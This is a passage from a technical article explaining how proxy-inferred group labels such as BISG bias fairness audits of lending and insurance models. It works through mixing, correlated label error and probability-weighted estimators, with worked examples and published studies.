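Jiang and Dobriban use the same device. They fix a target rate, solve the resulting linear problem, and repeat for a grid of targets.

Label errors cause a related problem in training. A bank that trains under demographic parity can calculate Lamy and colleagues' tightened tolerance once and use it throughout, but under false discovery rate parity the right tolerance differs for every candidate model. A tolerance of 5 points on the true gap corresponds to 3.2 points on the observed gap for the example lender's first model and 2.4 for its second. If the bank fixed one tolerance for the observed gap, a training algorithm could meet it by approving fewer members of M, as in the table above, without changing the true gap.

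The counts behind the rates are simpler. If label errors are unrelated to the decision and the outcome within each true group, every count in proxy group M is 75% of M's true count plus 5% of N's, whatever the model:

$$\text{false positives: } 0.75 \times 120 + 0.05 \times 640 = 122 \qquad\qquad \text{approvals: } 0.75 \times 600 + 0.05 \times 4{,}480 = 674$$

Dividing 122 by 674 is the only step that introduces model-dependent weights. An auditor can therefore reuse known label error rates across models by correcting the numerator and denominator separately. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* corrects for label errors this way.

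### Swapping the decision and the outcome

Kallus and colleagues prove their results for true positive and true negative rates, then exchange Y and Ŷ to get the matching results for positive and negative predictive values. The exchange is valid because both variables are binary and the algebra does not depend on which is the decision and which is the outcome.

In the 2×2 table for a true group, the exchange turns rows into columns. Group M's 480 approved repayers, divided by its 800 repayers, give a true positive rate of 60%. Divided by its 600 approvals, they give a positive predictive value of 80%. The exchange works on the mixing weights too. The formula of Lamy and colleagues for α among repayers becomes a formula for α among approved applicants once approval rates replace repayment rates:

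$$\alpha_{\text{approved}} = \frac{\alpha\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=N)}{(1-\alpha)\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=M) + \alpha\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=N)}$$

With α = 0.211 and approval rates of 30% and 56%, this gives 0.332, which matches the direct count of 224 out of 674.

The algebra is symmetrical for the two kinds of audit, but the lender being audited can change the weights in only one of them by switching models. The weights for predictive values depend on how often the lender approves each group, whereas those for equalized odds depend on how often each group repays, which does not change with the model. An auditor who has carefully estimated the shrinkage factor for true positive rates can therefore reuse it for next year's model if the applicants are similar, but needs to re-estimate the factor for false discovery rates for each new model.

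The false discovery rate conditions on the decision rather than the outcome, and the lender has the decision on file for every applicant. Errors in the group labels of rejected applicants don't affect this rate. Wastvedt and colleagues' bias formula for it involves only applicants whom the model approved, correctly or wrongly. To measure the proxy's errors for this purpose, an auditor therefore needs true group labels only for a sample of approved applicants.

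### When the independence condition holds

For false discovery and false omission rates, the outcome must be independent of the proxy label given the true group and the decision:

$$P(Y=y \mid \hat{Y}, A=a, \tilde{A}=j) = P(Y=y \mid \hat{Y}, A=a)$$

In the lending example, approved members of group M must default equally often whether the proxy labels them M or N, and the same must hold for repayment among rejected members. The independence assumption that Zhu and colleagues describe as common in research on proxies instead concerns the decision to approve or reject.

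The condition can hold even when the label is closely related to both approval and repayment. Suppose that the proxy and the lender's model both use addresses. Members of group M who live in mixed neighbourhoods are more likely to get the label N, more likely to repay and more likely to be approved. Group M's totals are the same as before, but the labels fall as follows:

| Members of group M | Labelled M | Labelled N |
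|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 300 |
| Rejected | 1,200 | 200 |
| Approval rate | 20% | 60% |
| Share who repay or would repay | 34% | 57% |
| Approved members who default | 20% | 20% |
| Rejected members who would repay | 22.9% | 22.9% |

The label helps predict repayment within group M. But the decision already reflects all the information the label carries about repayment, so the label doesn't improve the prediction among people with the same decision.

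With group N's labels unchanged, the false discovery rate in each proxy group is still an exact weighted average of the true groups' rates. The weights have changed, so the factor is now 0.51 and the observed gap is 2.9 points. But the condition for demographic parity fails badly. The observed approval rates are 27.6% and 56.2%, and the gap of 28.7 points is larger than the true gap of 26.

Liu and colleagues show why a good model tends to produce this pattern. They call a score *sufficient* for an attribute if, among people with the same score, the average outcome does not depend on the attribute. If a lender's score has an expected squared error ε higher than that of the best possible score that also uses the attribute, its average departure from sufficiency is at most 4√ε. For example, if ε is 0.0004, the repayment rate given both score and attribute differs from the rate given the score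 alone by at most 8 percentage points on average. The attribute can be anything, including a combination of true group and proxy label.

They also prove that, as ε shrinks, the average score must differ between the attribute's values whenever the average outcome does. Within group M, 57% of people labelled N repay and 34% of those labelled M do, so a nearly optimal score must be higher on average for those labelled N. Better scores therefore violate the analogue of the condition for demographic parity more clearly.

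The independence condition for equalized odds is most likely to hold when the proxy and the model use unrelated information, but for false discovery rates shared information helps, provided the model uses it well. Suppose the proxy used addresses but the lender ignored them, and neighbourhood predicted repayment. Approved members of M labelled N would then default less often than those labelled M, and the condition would fail.

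The argument's main weakness is that it applies to scores, while the audit covers decisions. Benger and Ligett point out that even a score perfectly calibrated in every group generally violates predictive parity once a single cut-off turns it into yes-or-no decisions. This happens because approved members of two groups can have different mixtures of high and middling scores. Demographic parity and equalized odds, by contrast, still hold after the cut-off if the score satisfies them.

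The same thing happens with proxy labels. Suppose half of the 600 approved members of group M have a 90% chance of repaying, half have a 70% chance, and the score equals each person's chance of repaying. If 200 of the 300 people labelled N have the higher score but only 100 of the 300 labelled M do, then 16.7% of those labelled N default, compared with 23.3% of those labelled M. The label doesn't help predict default once the score is known, but it does when only the decision is known. The observed gap is therefore 5.0 points instead of the 2.9 that the mixing formula predicts.

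An auditor who has the scores can reduce this problem by comparing default rates within narrow score bands. Liu and colleagues found that scores trained without a fairness constraint on the Adult census data and on defendants in Broward County, Florida, were fairly close to sufficient for a range of group attributes, including some the score did not use. These results make approximate independence at a given score a reasonable hypothesis to test for proxy labels, although the study did not set out to examine them.

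Many audits report several criteria from one set of labels, which requires more than either condition alone. Under the condition for equalized odds, people in the same true group with the same outcome face the same label error rate whether the lender approves or rejects them. Under the condition for predictive values, people in the same true group with the same decision face the same label error rate whether they repay or default. If all four combinations of decision and outcome occur in the group, an auditor who relies on both conditions is therefore assuming that the label error rate is the same in all four. This assumption holds in the original example population but not in the address-based example above.

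### The criteria side by side

In the original example population, label error rates are the same for every decision and outcome, so the criteria differ only in the share of people in C who belong to group M. That share ranges from 11.8% among approved applicants to 28.5% among rejected ones, and the shrinkage factor rises with it.

| Criterion | E: what is counted | C: who is looked at | Mixing weights | Independence condition | Group M's share of C | Shrinkage factor |
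|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ = 1 | Everyone | P(A ∣ Ã) | Ŷ independent of Ã, given A | 20.0% | 0.728 |
| Equal accuracy | Ŷ = Y | Everyone | P(A ∣ Ã) | Whether Ŷ = Y independent of Ã, given A | 20.0% | 0.728 |
| Equalized odds, true positive half | Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1 | P(A ∣ Ã, Y = 1) | Ŷ independent of Ã, given A and Y = 1 | 14.3% | 0.672 |
| Equalized odds, false positive half | Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0 | P(A ∣ Ã, Y = 0) | Ŷ independent of Ã, given A and Y = 0 | 27.3% | 0.759 |
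| False discovery rate parity | Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1 | P(A ∣ Ã, Ŷ = 1), set by the model | Y independent of Ã, given A and Ŷ = 1 | 11.8% | 0.634 |
| False omission rate parity | Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0 | P(A ∣ Ã, Ŷ = 0), set by the model | Y independent of Ã, given A and Ŷ = 0 | 28.5% | 0.762 |

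## When proxy errors depend on the decision or the outcome

The independence condition fails when the people a proxy mislabels differ from the rest of their true group in decisions or outcomes, which can easily happen when the proxy uses addresses. Shrinkage then explains only part of the difference between the observed gap and the true one.

### The extra term

Write r_a for true group *a*'s rate within C, and r_{a,j} for the rate among its members labelled *j*. For any labels at all, the rate in proxy group *j* is

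$$\tilde{r}_j = \sum_a P(A=a \mid C, \tilde{A}=j)\,r_a \;+\; \sum_a P(A=a \mid C, \tilde{A}=j)\,(r_{a,j}-r_a)$$

The first sum is the mixing formula. The second sum is the extra term, which compares the members of each true group who have label *j* with that whole group. Under the independence condition, every difference in the second sum is zero.

If the mislabelled members of M have a higher approval rate than the group as a whole, the correctly labelled members must have a lower one. With two groups, one number per group is therefore enough. Let D_M be the rate among mislabelled members of M minus the rate among correctly labelled members, and define D_N the same way for N. A little algebra gives

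$$\tilde{r}_N-\tilde{r}_M = (1-\alpha-\beta)(r_N-r_M) + k_M D_M - k_N D_N \qquad\qquad k_a=\frac{p_a\,e_a(1-e_a)}{q_M\,q_N}$$

Within C, p_a is group *a*'s share of the people, e_a is the fraction of that group that the proxy mislabels, and q_M and q_N are the shares of people the proxy labels M and N. For approval rates in the example population, k_M is 0.244 and k_N is 0.247.

In the earlier variant of that population, the proxy and the lender's model both use addresses. The lender approves 60% of the mislabelled members of M and 20% of the correctly labelled ones, so D_M is 40 points. Mixing cuts the true gap from 26 points to 18.92, and the extra term adds 9.75, so the observed gap is 28.67 points.

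The extra term can change the observed gap much more than this. Suppose the lender approves every mislabelled member of N and no mislabelled member of M. The approval rate is then 52.6% in proxy group M and 50.4% in proxy group N, so the lender seems to favour M slightly. If it instead approves every mislabelled member of M and no mislabelled member of N, the observed gap is 56.2 points in favour of N. In both cases the true approval rates are still 30% for M and 56% for N, and the label error rates are unchanged.

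Parity on the true attribute also no longer implies parity on the proxy, because the extra term does not depend on the true gap. Suppose the lender approves 40% of each group, but within M it approves 55% of the mislabelled members and 35% of the correctly labelled ones. The true gap is zero, but the observed gap is 4.9 points. D_M and D_N also depend on the model, so two models' gaps may not shrink in the same proportion, and ranking the models by their observed gaps can give the wrong order even for demographic parity.

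Under realistic assumptions, the estimators that fair-lending analysts commonly use are inconsistent, meaning that they do not converge on the true disparity as the sample grows (*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, 2025).

### Two neighbourhoods

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a town of two neighbourhoods, one high-income and one low-income. Groups *a* and *b* each have 100 members. The proxy assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood, so it labels all the high-income residents *a* and all the low-income residents *b*.

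| Neighbourhood | Members of *a* | Members of *b* | Income-only policy | Policy favouring *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | Approves everyone | Approves 70% of *a*, 80% of *b* |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | Approves nobody | Approves 20% of *a*, 30% of *b* |

Under the income-only policy, the lender approves 70% of group *a* and 30% of group *b*, a true gap of 40 points. The proxy groups are the two neighbourhoods, so their approval rates are 100% and 0% and the measured gap is 100 points. In each proxy group, 30% of people are mislabelled, which gives a shrinkage factor of 0.4, so mixing alone would reduce the gap to 16 points. The extra term adds the other 84 points because every mislabelled member of *a* lives in the low-income neighbourhood and is rejected, while every mislabelled member of *b* lives in the high-income one and is approved.

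Under the other policy, the approval rate in each neighbourhood is 10 points higher for members of *b* than for members of *a*. Group *a* still has a higher overall approval rate, 55% against 45%, because more of its members live in the high-income neighbourhood. The approval rate is 73% in that neighbourhood and 27% in the other, so the gap measured by proxy is 46 points, while the true gap is 10.

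### Variation between places and within them

Chen and colleagues trace these errors to two sources: differences in approval rates between neighbourhoods for people from the same group, and differences between groups within the same neighbourhood. Their theorem covers the thresholded estimator, which assigns a person to a group only if their predicted probability of belonging to it passes a cut-off, and leaves everyone else out of the comparison.

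For a group *u*, the theorem uses two differences. Δ₁(u) looks at people labelled *u* and subtracts the true members' rate from the outsiders' rate. Δ₂(u) looks at true members of *u* and subtracts the rate of those who got the label from the rate of those who did not. The paper attaches three coefficients to these differences, but the coefficients combine, and the large-sample error in the group's rate becomes

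$$\tilde{r}_u-r_u = P(A\neq u \mid \tilde{A}=u)\,\Delta_1(u) \;-\; P(\tilde{A}\neq u \mid A=u)\,\Delta_2(u)$$

Δ₁, which roughly measures variation within places, is multiplied by the share of the proxy group that is not in the true group. Δ₂, which roughly measures variation between places, is multiplied by the share of the true group that the proxy misses.

Under the policy favouring *b*, both shares are 0.3 for each group. For group *a*, Δ₁ is 80 − 70 = 10 points and Δ₂ is 20 − 70 = −50 points, so the error is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 18 points. The error for group *b* is −18 points, and the difference between the two errors is the 36-point overestimate. Chen and colleagues use this example to illustrate variation within a place, but by their theorem such variation accounts for only 6 of the 36 points, and the difference between neighbourhoods accounts for the other 30.

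The theorem yields a simple set of conditions under which a proxy must overstate the gap between an advantaged group *a* and a disadvantaged group *b*:

- People wrongly labelled *a* do at least as well as the members of *a* who carry that label.
- People wrongly labelled *b* do no better than the members of *b* who carry that label.
- Members of *a* whom the proxy misses do no better than those it finds.
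- Members of *b* whom the proxy misses do at least as well as those it finds.

The two sides must differ in at least one of these comparisons. If all four are reversed, the proxy understates the gap. When they conflict, as they usually will, the result depends on the sizes of the two shares in the formula.

The cut-off matters here because people without a label count as missed. Raising it usually removes outsiders from a proxy group but also leaves more of the true group out. The missed share exceeds the outsider share whenever the proxy group is smaller than the true group, which is typical at high cut-offs. Variation between places then dominates, and in segregated cities it usually pushes the measured gap up. (In mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that the overestimate did tend to grow with the cut-off.)

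They also simulated three neighbourhoods in which 20%, 50% and 80% of residents belonged to group *a*. A cut-off of 0.75 excluded the evenly mixed neighbourhood from the audit. Income varied only between neighbourhoods, and the overestimate grew when they made approval depend more strongly on it. In a separate run, they varied the income difference between neighbours from different groups. The overestimate was largest when members of *b* earned more than their neighbours from *a*, and it fell as the difference shifted in favour of *a*.

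### Separating mixing from correlated error in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measure both effects on the same data. They matched car insurance premiums from a comparison website to 1.85 million North Carolina voters. The premiums cover the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters, and each is a quote for the same hypothetical driver, who has a clean record, good credit, a 2017 Honda Accord and the minimum legal cover. The premiums are monthly averages, so the gaps below are in dollars a month.

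Because the driver is always the same, racial differences in these premiums can come only from where people live, their age and their sex, so the data cannot show whether insurers treat individual drivers differently by race. The data are still a good test of proxies, because both the price and the BIFSG label depend on the ZIP code.

Xin and colleagues ran three regressions:

1. They regressed premiums on self-reported race. With no other variables, this gives each group's average premium minus the White average.
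2. They gave each person the average premium of that person's self-reported group and regressed these averages on the BIFSG labels, which, as described earlier, leaves only mixing.
3. They regressed the actual premiums on the BIFSG labels, as an auditor without self-reported race would.

The third result minus the second is the contribution of correlated error. A person's premium is the average for their true group plus a remainder, and the third regression adds the remainders back. If BIFSG's mistakes were unrelated to premiums, the remainders would average nearly zero in groups this large.

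| Premium compared with White voters, dollars a month | Self-reported race | Mixing only | BIFSG label | Added by correlated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.09 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.71 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 0.80 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.60 |

The confusion matrix reproduces the mixing figure for Black voters. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% were Black and 21.6% were White, with a few from other groups. Weighting the group averages by these shares gives people labelled Black an average $2.08 above the White average. The same calculation puts people labelled White $0.37 above it, mainly because 10.7% of them were Black. The difference between the two labelled groups is therefore $1.71.

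Mixing therefore removes 94 cents of the true Black–White gap, and correlated error adds $1.71. The proxy overstates the gap by 29%, even though more than a quarter of the people it labels Black are not Black. For Hispanic voters, correlated error adds back most, but not all, of what mixing removes, so the proxy slightly understates the gap.

A regulator would normally adjust for legitimate rating factors. With age and sex in the regression, the Black–White gap is $2.55 using self-reported race and $3.26 using the proxy. Adding each ZIP code's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate lowers these gaps to $1.74 and $2.27, but the proxy still overstates the gap by about 30%.

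For the other three groups, the adjusted gaps by self-reported race and by proxy differ by less than six cents. This close match is not reassuring for Others, because only 20% of the people given that label had reported that category. Including so many people from other categories must have lowered the estimated gap considerably, so correlated error happened to raise it by about the same amount.

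### What the ZIP codes show

Xin and colleagues looked for the source of the correlated error. For each ZIP code, they calculated how many more Black voters lived there than the statewide share would predict, and compared this difference with the number of people labelled Black minus the number who reported being Black. They did the same for White voters.

BIFSG exaggerates racial differences between places, making heavily Black areas look more Black and heavily White areas look more White. In a ZIP code with the statewide racial mix, it assigned about 541 too few Black labels. For every 100 Black voters above the number the statewide share predicts, the count of Black labels rose by about 22 relative to the reported number of Black voters. The shortfall therefore disappeared at about 2,400 Black voters above the predicted number, and ZIP codes beyond that point got too many Black labels.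 The corresponding increase for White voters was 18 per 100.

(The paper defines the label error the other way round, as reported minus labelled. But its regression intercepts, 698 for White voters and −541 for Black voters, equal the average labelled count minus the average reported count, so the regression must have used that order.)

Black voters in ZIP codes with an unusually large Black population also had higher premiums than Black voters elsewhere, and White voters in unusually White areas had lower premiums than other White voters. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of variation between places. The proxy tends to miss Black voters in areas where premiums are low, so the Black voters it identifies have higher premiums than Black voters in general.

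The part of the label error that a ZIP code's racial makeup could not predict was still associated with premiums, even after adjustment for income, poverty and unemployment. The evidence comes from only 100 ZIP codes and is moderate for White voters (p < 0.01) and weaker for Black voters (p < 0.05).

Xin and colleagues conclude that misclassification increases in racially homogeneous areas, but they count only net errors, which can't establish this. If BIFSG labels 500 Black voters White and 500 White voters Black in a ZIP code, the net error is zero despite 1,000 wrong labels. The regressions show that BIFSG tends to overcount the locally over-represented group, but they don't show that it mislabels more people in homogeneous areas.

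### Lending studies that found overestimates

Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending*, had already found the same pattern when they compared BISG with self-reported race on about 190,000 mortgages. Their client was the American Financial Services Association, a trade group whose members were then facing BISG-based enforcement over car loans.

Based on self-reported race, Black borrowers paid 14.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than White borrowers in annual percentage rate. The gap estimated with BISG was 26.4 basis points. For Hispanic borrowers, the gap was 19.0 basis points by self-report and 29.7 with BISG. These gaps are not adjusted for credit score or any other factor, and the BISG estimates used probabilities rather than labels.

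Baines and Courchane also tested labels on 292,000 applications, and their counts supply real values for the two shares in the theorem:

| Cut-off | Black applicants the proxy missed | Outsiders among those labelled Black |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| 80% | 75.8% | 22.4% |

At the higher cut-off, a difference between missed and labelled Black applicants counts more than three times as much as an equal difference between outsiders and true members. BISG missed more Black and Hispanic applicants at higher credit scores and incomes, and the 80% cut-off missed 98% of Black applicants in census tracts that were less than 10% Black. The people it labelled Black were therefore poorer and had lower credit scores than Black applicants in general, which would raise their measured interest rates.

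A trade group sponsored the report, which is a reason for care, especially with its recommendations on enforcement. But the direction of the result fits both the theory and the later findings from North Carolina. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, ran a similar comparison at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. Chen's and Xin's teams both cite this study as evidence of overestimation. Zhang found that assigning each borrower to their most probable BISG group gave more accurate estimates of mortgage pricing gaps than the labelling practices then in use.

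### A lending study that found attenuation

Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found the opposite in small-business lending. They studied about 12,000 applicants on Lendio, an online loan marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. Lendio did not record race, so they inferred it from LinkedIn photographs, using a trained classifier followed by manual review. This benchmark measures how others are likely to perceive a person, but its correlation with self-reported race was 0.87 in a separate set of pandemic relief loans.

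By photograph, lenders approved 8.5% of applications from non-Black owners and 6.2% of those from Black owners, a gap of 2.3 points. By BISG, the gap was 1.3 points. Approval rates for the four combinations show why:

| | BISG label: Black | BISG label: not Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black by photograph | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Not Black by photograph | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Within each true group, the label made little difference to approval. The approval rate for Black applicants BISG missed was only 1.1 points higher than for those it identified, and non-Black applicants wrongly labelled Black were approved at almost the same rate as other non-Black applicants. Based on these rounded rates, mixing alone would have left a gap of roughly 1 point, and correlated error added a few tenths of a point. Mixing had a much larger effect than correlated error, as it does when the independence condition nearly holds.

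The label errors were far from random. The main evidence is from the relief loans, but the Lendio data showed similar patterns. Among relief-loan borrowers identified as Black by photograph or by BISG, living in a ZIP code with an above-median Black population lowered by 27 percentage points the chance of being a Black borrower whom BISG missed. Having a postgraduate degree raised that chance. But errors related to income or education bias an audit only to the extent that those traits also affect the rate it measures. Lenders' approvals on Lendio varied little with income or education, while mortgage rates and ZIP-based insurance premiums vary with them much more.

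(More segregated areas had fewer label errors in total, according to Greenwald and colleagues, which is a further reason to read the ZIP-level results from North Carolina as being about direction rather than number.)

Attenuation also occurs outside small-business lending. Xin and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Voicu in which proxies understated gaps in some mortgage regressions, depending on how the analyst used the proxies. The direction of the bias depends on the outcome and the method, so a finding from mortgage pricing is weak evidence of how a proxy will affect estimated approval rates for car loans.

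### When lenders know the proxy

An audit can itself cause proxy errors to correlate with decisions. Greenwald and colleagues model a lender that gets less value from loans to one group and faces a regulator that measures the approval gap with BISG. The lender gets no credit for approving Black applicants whom BISG fails to label Black, but full credit for approving non-Black applicants whom BISG labels Black. It therefore approves more applicants to whom BISG assigns a high probability of being Black, whatever their race.

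In the model fitted to the Lendio data, the true gap in approval rates without regulation is 4.4 percentage points. If the regulator requires equal approval rates as measured with BISG, both groups appear to have a rate of 8.07%. The true rates are 8.24% for non-Black applicants and 7.15% for Black applicants, a gap of 1.1 points that the audit doesn't detect.

The Lendio figures only weakly support the idea that lenders do this. The paper points out that lenders approved non-Black applicants whom BISG labelled Black more often (8.7%) than Black applicants whom it missed (6.7%), but these groups also differ in true race. The model's distinctive prediction is that, among Black applicants, those whom BISG misses should do worse than those it labels Black. They did better, although their higher incomes and education could have masked a response to the audit.

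### What breaks each criterion's condition

For demographic parity, the condition fails whenever approval varies with something that also affects the label. The clearest example is a credit model that uses place of residence and is audited with a proxy built from place of residence. Removing the address from the model may not be enough, because income and credit history also vary by neighbourhood. A surname-only proxy avoids most of this problem, but the condition could still fail if people who took the surname of a spouse from another group differ in income from the rest of their own group.

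The condition for **equal accuracy** fails when the proxy and the model tend to make errors on the same people. Recent movers are one example. Recent immigrants may be another, since they could have both a surname missing from the Census tables and a short credit history.

Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome, which removes the part of the correlation due to repayment. The condition still fails if the model uses neighbourhood as a rough predictor of risk and so rejects more repayers in poor areas than in rich ones.

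The condition for **false discovery and false omission rates** can fail when the model leaves out information, such as a link between neighbourhood and repayment. A lender that stops using addresses may bring the conditions for demographic parity and equalized odds closer to holding but break the one for false discovery rates. A local factory closure after the loans go out would also break it, however good the model was when the loans were made.

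Labels recorded by staff can violate any of these conditions. A loan officer who decides on an application and also records the applicant's apparent race may let one judgement affect the other. In health care, patients who receive a treatment may see staff more often, which gives them more chances to get a wrong label corrected.

The table gives an invented case for each criterion, using the counts from the example population. The proxy still mislabels 25% of group M and 5% of group N within each conditioning event, and group N's errors are random. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap is in the opposite direction to the true gap.

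| Criterion | What goes wrong | Rate among mislabelled members of M | Rate among correctly labelled members of M | True gap | Mixing only | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Model and proxy both use addresses | 60% approved | 20% approved | 26.0 | 18.9 | 28.7 |
| Equal accuracy | Model and proxy both fail on recent movers | 72% correct | 80% correct | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
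| Equalized odds, true positive half | Model marks down repayers in poor areas | 75% approved | 55% approved | 20.0 | 13.4 | 17.6 |
| Equalized odds, false positive half | Model marks up defaulters in rich areas | 16% approved | 8% approved | 10.0 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| False discovery rate parity | Model ignores addresses that predict default | 14% default | 22% default | 5.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| False omission rate parity | Model ignores addresses that predict repayment | 32% would repay | 19.8% would repay | 4.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

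In three of the six cases, correlated error happens to bring the observed gap closer to the true one without overshooting. An auditor who assumed independence and divided those gaps by the shrinkage factor would overcorrect. For the true positive rate, the observed 17.6 points would become 26.3, when the true gap is 20. The gap reverses only for equal accuracy. The mislabelled members differ from the others by just 8 points there, but the true gap is so small that even this modest correlation outweighs it.

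## Auditing with membership probabilities instead of labels

An auditor who assigns everyone to their most probable group treats a 51% chance of belonging to group M the same as a 99% chance. The probability-weighted estimator instead uses the probabilities themselves, so an applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to M counts as 0.7 of a member of M and 0.3 of a member of N. It relies on an assumption other than the independence condition, and when that assumption fails, it usually underestimates the gap.

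### One formula for every criterion

Chen and colleagues proposed the estimator for approval rates, and Wastvedt and colleagues extended it to the other criteria. Let Z stand for the proxy variables, such as surname and address, and let w_a = P(A = a | Z) be a person's predicted probability of belonging to group *a*. Two yes-or-no functions of the outcome and the decision define the rate. The function h₁ equals 1 for people in C, and h₂ equals 1 for people with the event E. The estimated rate for group *a* is

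$$\tilde{r}_a = \frac{\sum_i w_{a,i}\,h_{1,i}\,h_{2,i}}{\sum_i w_{a,i}\,h_{1,i}}$$

With perfect information, w_a would be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and the formula would give the true rate.

The table lists Wastvedt and colleagues' choices of h₁ and h₂, with gaps in percentage points for the example population. For the last column, the auditor gives everyone labelled M a 78.9% probability of belonging to M and everyone labelled N a 6.2% probability. These are the true shares of each labelled group that belong to M.

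| Metric | Criterion | h₁ | h₂ | True gap | Gap by label | Gap by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Demographic parity | 1 | Ŷ | 26.0 | 18.9 | 13.2 |
| Error rate | Equal accuracy | 1 | 1 if Y ≠ Ŷ | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| False negative rate | Equalized odds, true positive half | Y | 1 − Ŷ | 20.0 | 13.4 | 8.8 |
| False positive rate | Equalized odds, false positive half | 1 − Y | Ŷ | 10.0 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
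| Positive predictive value | False discovery rate parity | Ŷ | Y | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Negative predictive value | False omission rate parity | 1 − Ŷ | 1 − Y | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

Weighting by the probabilities shrinks every gap more than using the labels does, even though the probabilities are exactly right. This is because each proxy group is already a mixture of M and N, and the weights mix the two proxy groups again.

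### When weighting gives the right gap

For approval rates, Chen and colleagues prove that with correct probabilities and a large sample, the error approaches

$$\tilde{r}_a - r_a \;\to\; -\,\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{A=a\},\,\hat{Y} \mid Z)\big]}{P(A=a)}$$

The covariance is positive at a given Z if members of group *a* are approved more often than other people with the same surname and address. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and a tract, 50 from each of two groups, and the lender approves 40 from group *a* and 20 from group *b*. Each applicant has a 50% probability of belonging to either group, so the estimator assigns 30 approvals to each group, which shifts ten from *a* to *b*. Ten per 100 applicants is a covariance of 0.1. Dividing by group *a*'s share of the applicants, 0.5, gives an error of 20 percentage points, so the estimated approval rate for *a* is 60% instead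 of 80%.

The error disappears if all groups have the same approval rate among people with the same Z. This is true when an algorithm makes the decisions and Z includes all its inputs. Chen and colleagues confirmed it by simulating approvals that depended only on income and using income to predict race. It also holds in their two-neighbourhood town under the income-only policy, where weighting gives the true gap of 40 points and labels give 100.

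Lenders' models normally use credit history, debts and income, none of which BISG uses. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* therefore calls the assumption unsound for most fair-lending work, since race is related to approval in many ways that surname and address do not capture.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) shows why the resulting error usually hides disparities. If one of two groups has a higher approval rate at every combination of surname and place, weighting must understate its advantage. Weighting overstates the gap if the disadvantaged group does better than its neighbours. Under the town's other policy, which favours group *b* within each neighbourhood, weighting gives a gap of 18.4 points when the true gap is 10.

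### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues checked both approaches against self-reported race in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public records omit names, so the proxy used only location. Each applicant's probabilities were the racial shares of the adult population in their census tract. For example, every applicant from one Alabama tract had an 86% probability of being White, 10% Black, 2% Hispanic and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander.

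Using labels underestimated the approval rates of Black and Hispanic applicants at all three cut-offs (0.5, 0.8 and 0.9), while the estimate for White applicants was about right. The measured gaps between White applicants and the other two groups were therefore too large, especially at high cut-offs. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

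Weighting by membership probabilities understated the same gaps. Most people lived in tracts where White applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and under this pattern the covariance makes the estimated disparity too small.

The smaller error at a cut-off of 0.5 is not a reason to prefer that value. Chen and colleagues attribute it to two effects that partly cancelled, and they warn that this may not happen in other data. Black and Hispanic applicants whom the proxy missed had higher approval rates than those it labelled, which widened the measured gap, but differences between neighbours narrowed it. For the gap between White and Asian applicants, labels could give an estimate that was too high or too low, while the weighted estimate was only slightly too low.

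The true gap does not have to lie between the two estimates. In the example population, both are too small. Using probabilities can also overestimate the gap, as in Baines and Courchane, whose inflated estimates of mortgage pricing gaps came from BISG probabilities.

### Error rates and predictive values

The covariance result covers only rates whose denominator is the whole group. For the other criteria, the weights also change the denominator. Wastvedt and colleagues' bias formula covers any choice of h₁ and h₂. Write r̄ for the rate among everyone in C, whatever their group. In a large sample,

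$$\tilde{r}_a - r_a = \frac{(1-\tilde{r}_a)\,\bar{r}\,\epsilon \;-\; \tilde{r}_a\,(1-\bar{r})\,\epsilon'}{P(A=a \mid C)}$$

The sensitivity parameters, ε and ε′, are average errors in the predicted probabilities. For the false negative rate, ε is the average predicted probability of belonging to group *a* among rejected repayers, minus the group's true share of those repayers. The parameter ε′ is the same difference among approved repayers.

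In the example population, group M makes up 25.0% of rejected repayers, but the average probability of membership in M among all rejected repayers is 22.5%, so ε is −2.5 points. Among approved repayers, M's share is 11.1% and the average probability is 15.5%, so ε′ is +4.4 points. The formula gives a bias of −9.8 points, so the estimated false negative rate for M is 30.2% instead of 40%.

In practice, an auditor doesn't know ε or ε′ but can try a range of values. The audit data supply r̃ and r̄. For error rates that condition on the outcome, P(A = a | C) may be available from an outside source, such as published disease rates by race. For predictive values, C depends on the model's decisions, so the share P(A = a | C) is usually a third unknown. Combining the smallest ε with the largest ε′ gives one end of the range of possible biases, and combining the largest ε with the smallest ε′ gives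 the other. The true share must also lie between 0 and 1, which rules out some values. The auditor can resample the data to account for sampling error.

(Wastvedt and colleagues add the estimated bias to the weighted rate. Since the formula defines bias as the estimate minus the truth, the correction should subtract it. The mistake doesn't change the resulting interval if the ranges for both parameters are symmetrical around zero.)

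They also offer a bound that doesn't require choosing values for ε and ε′:

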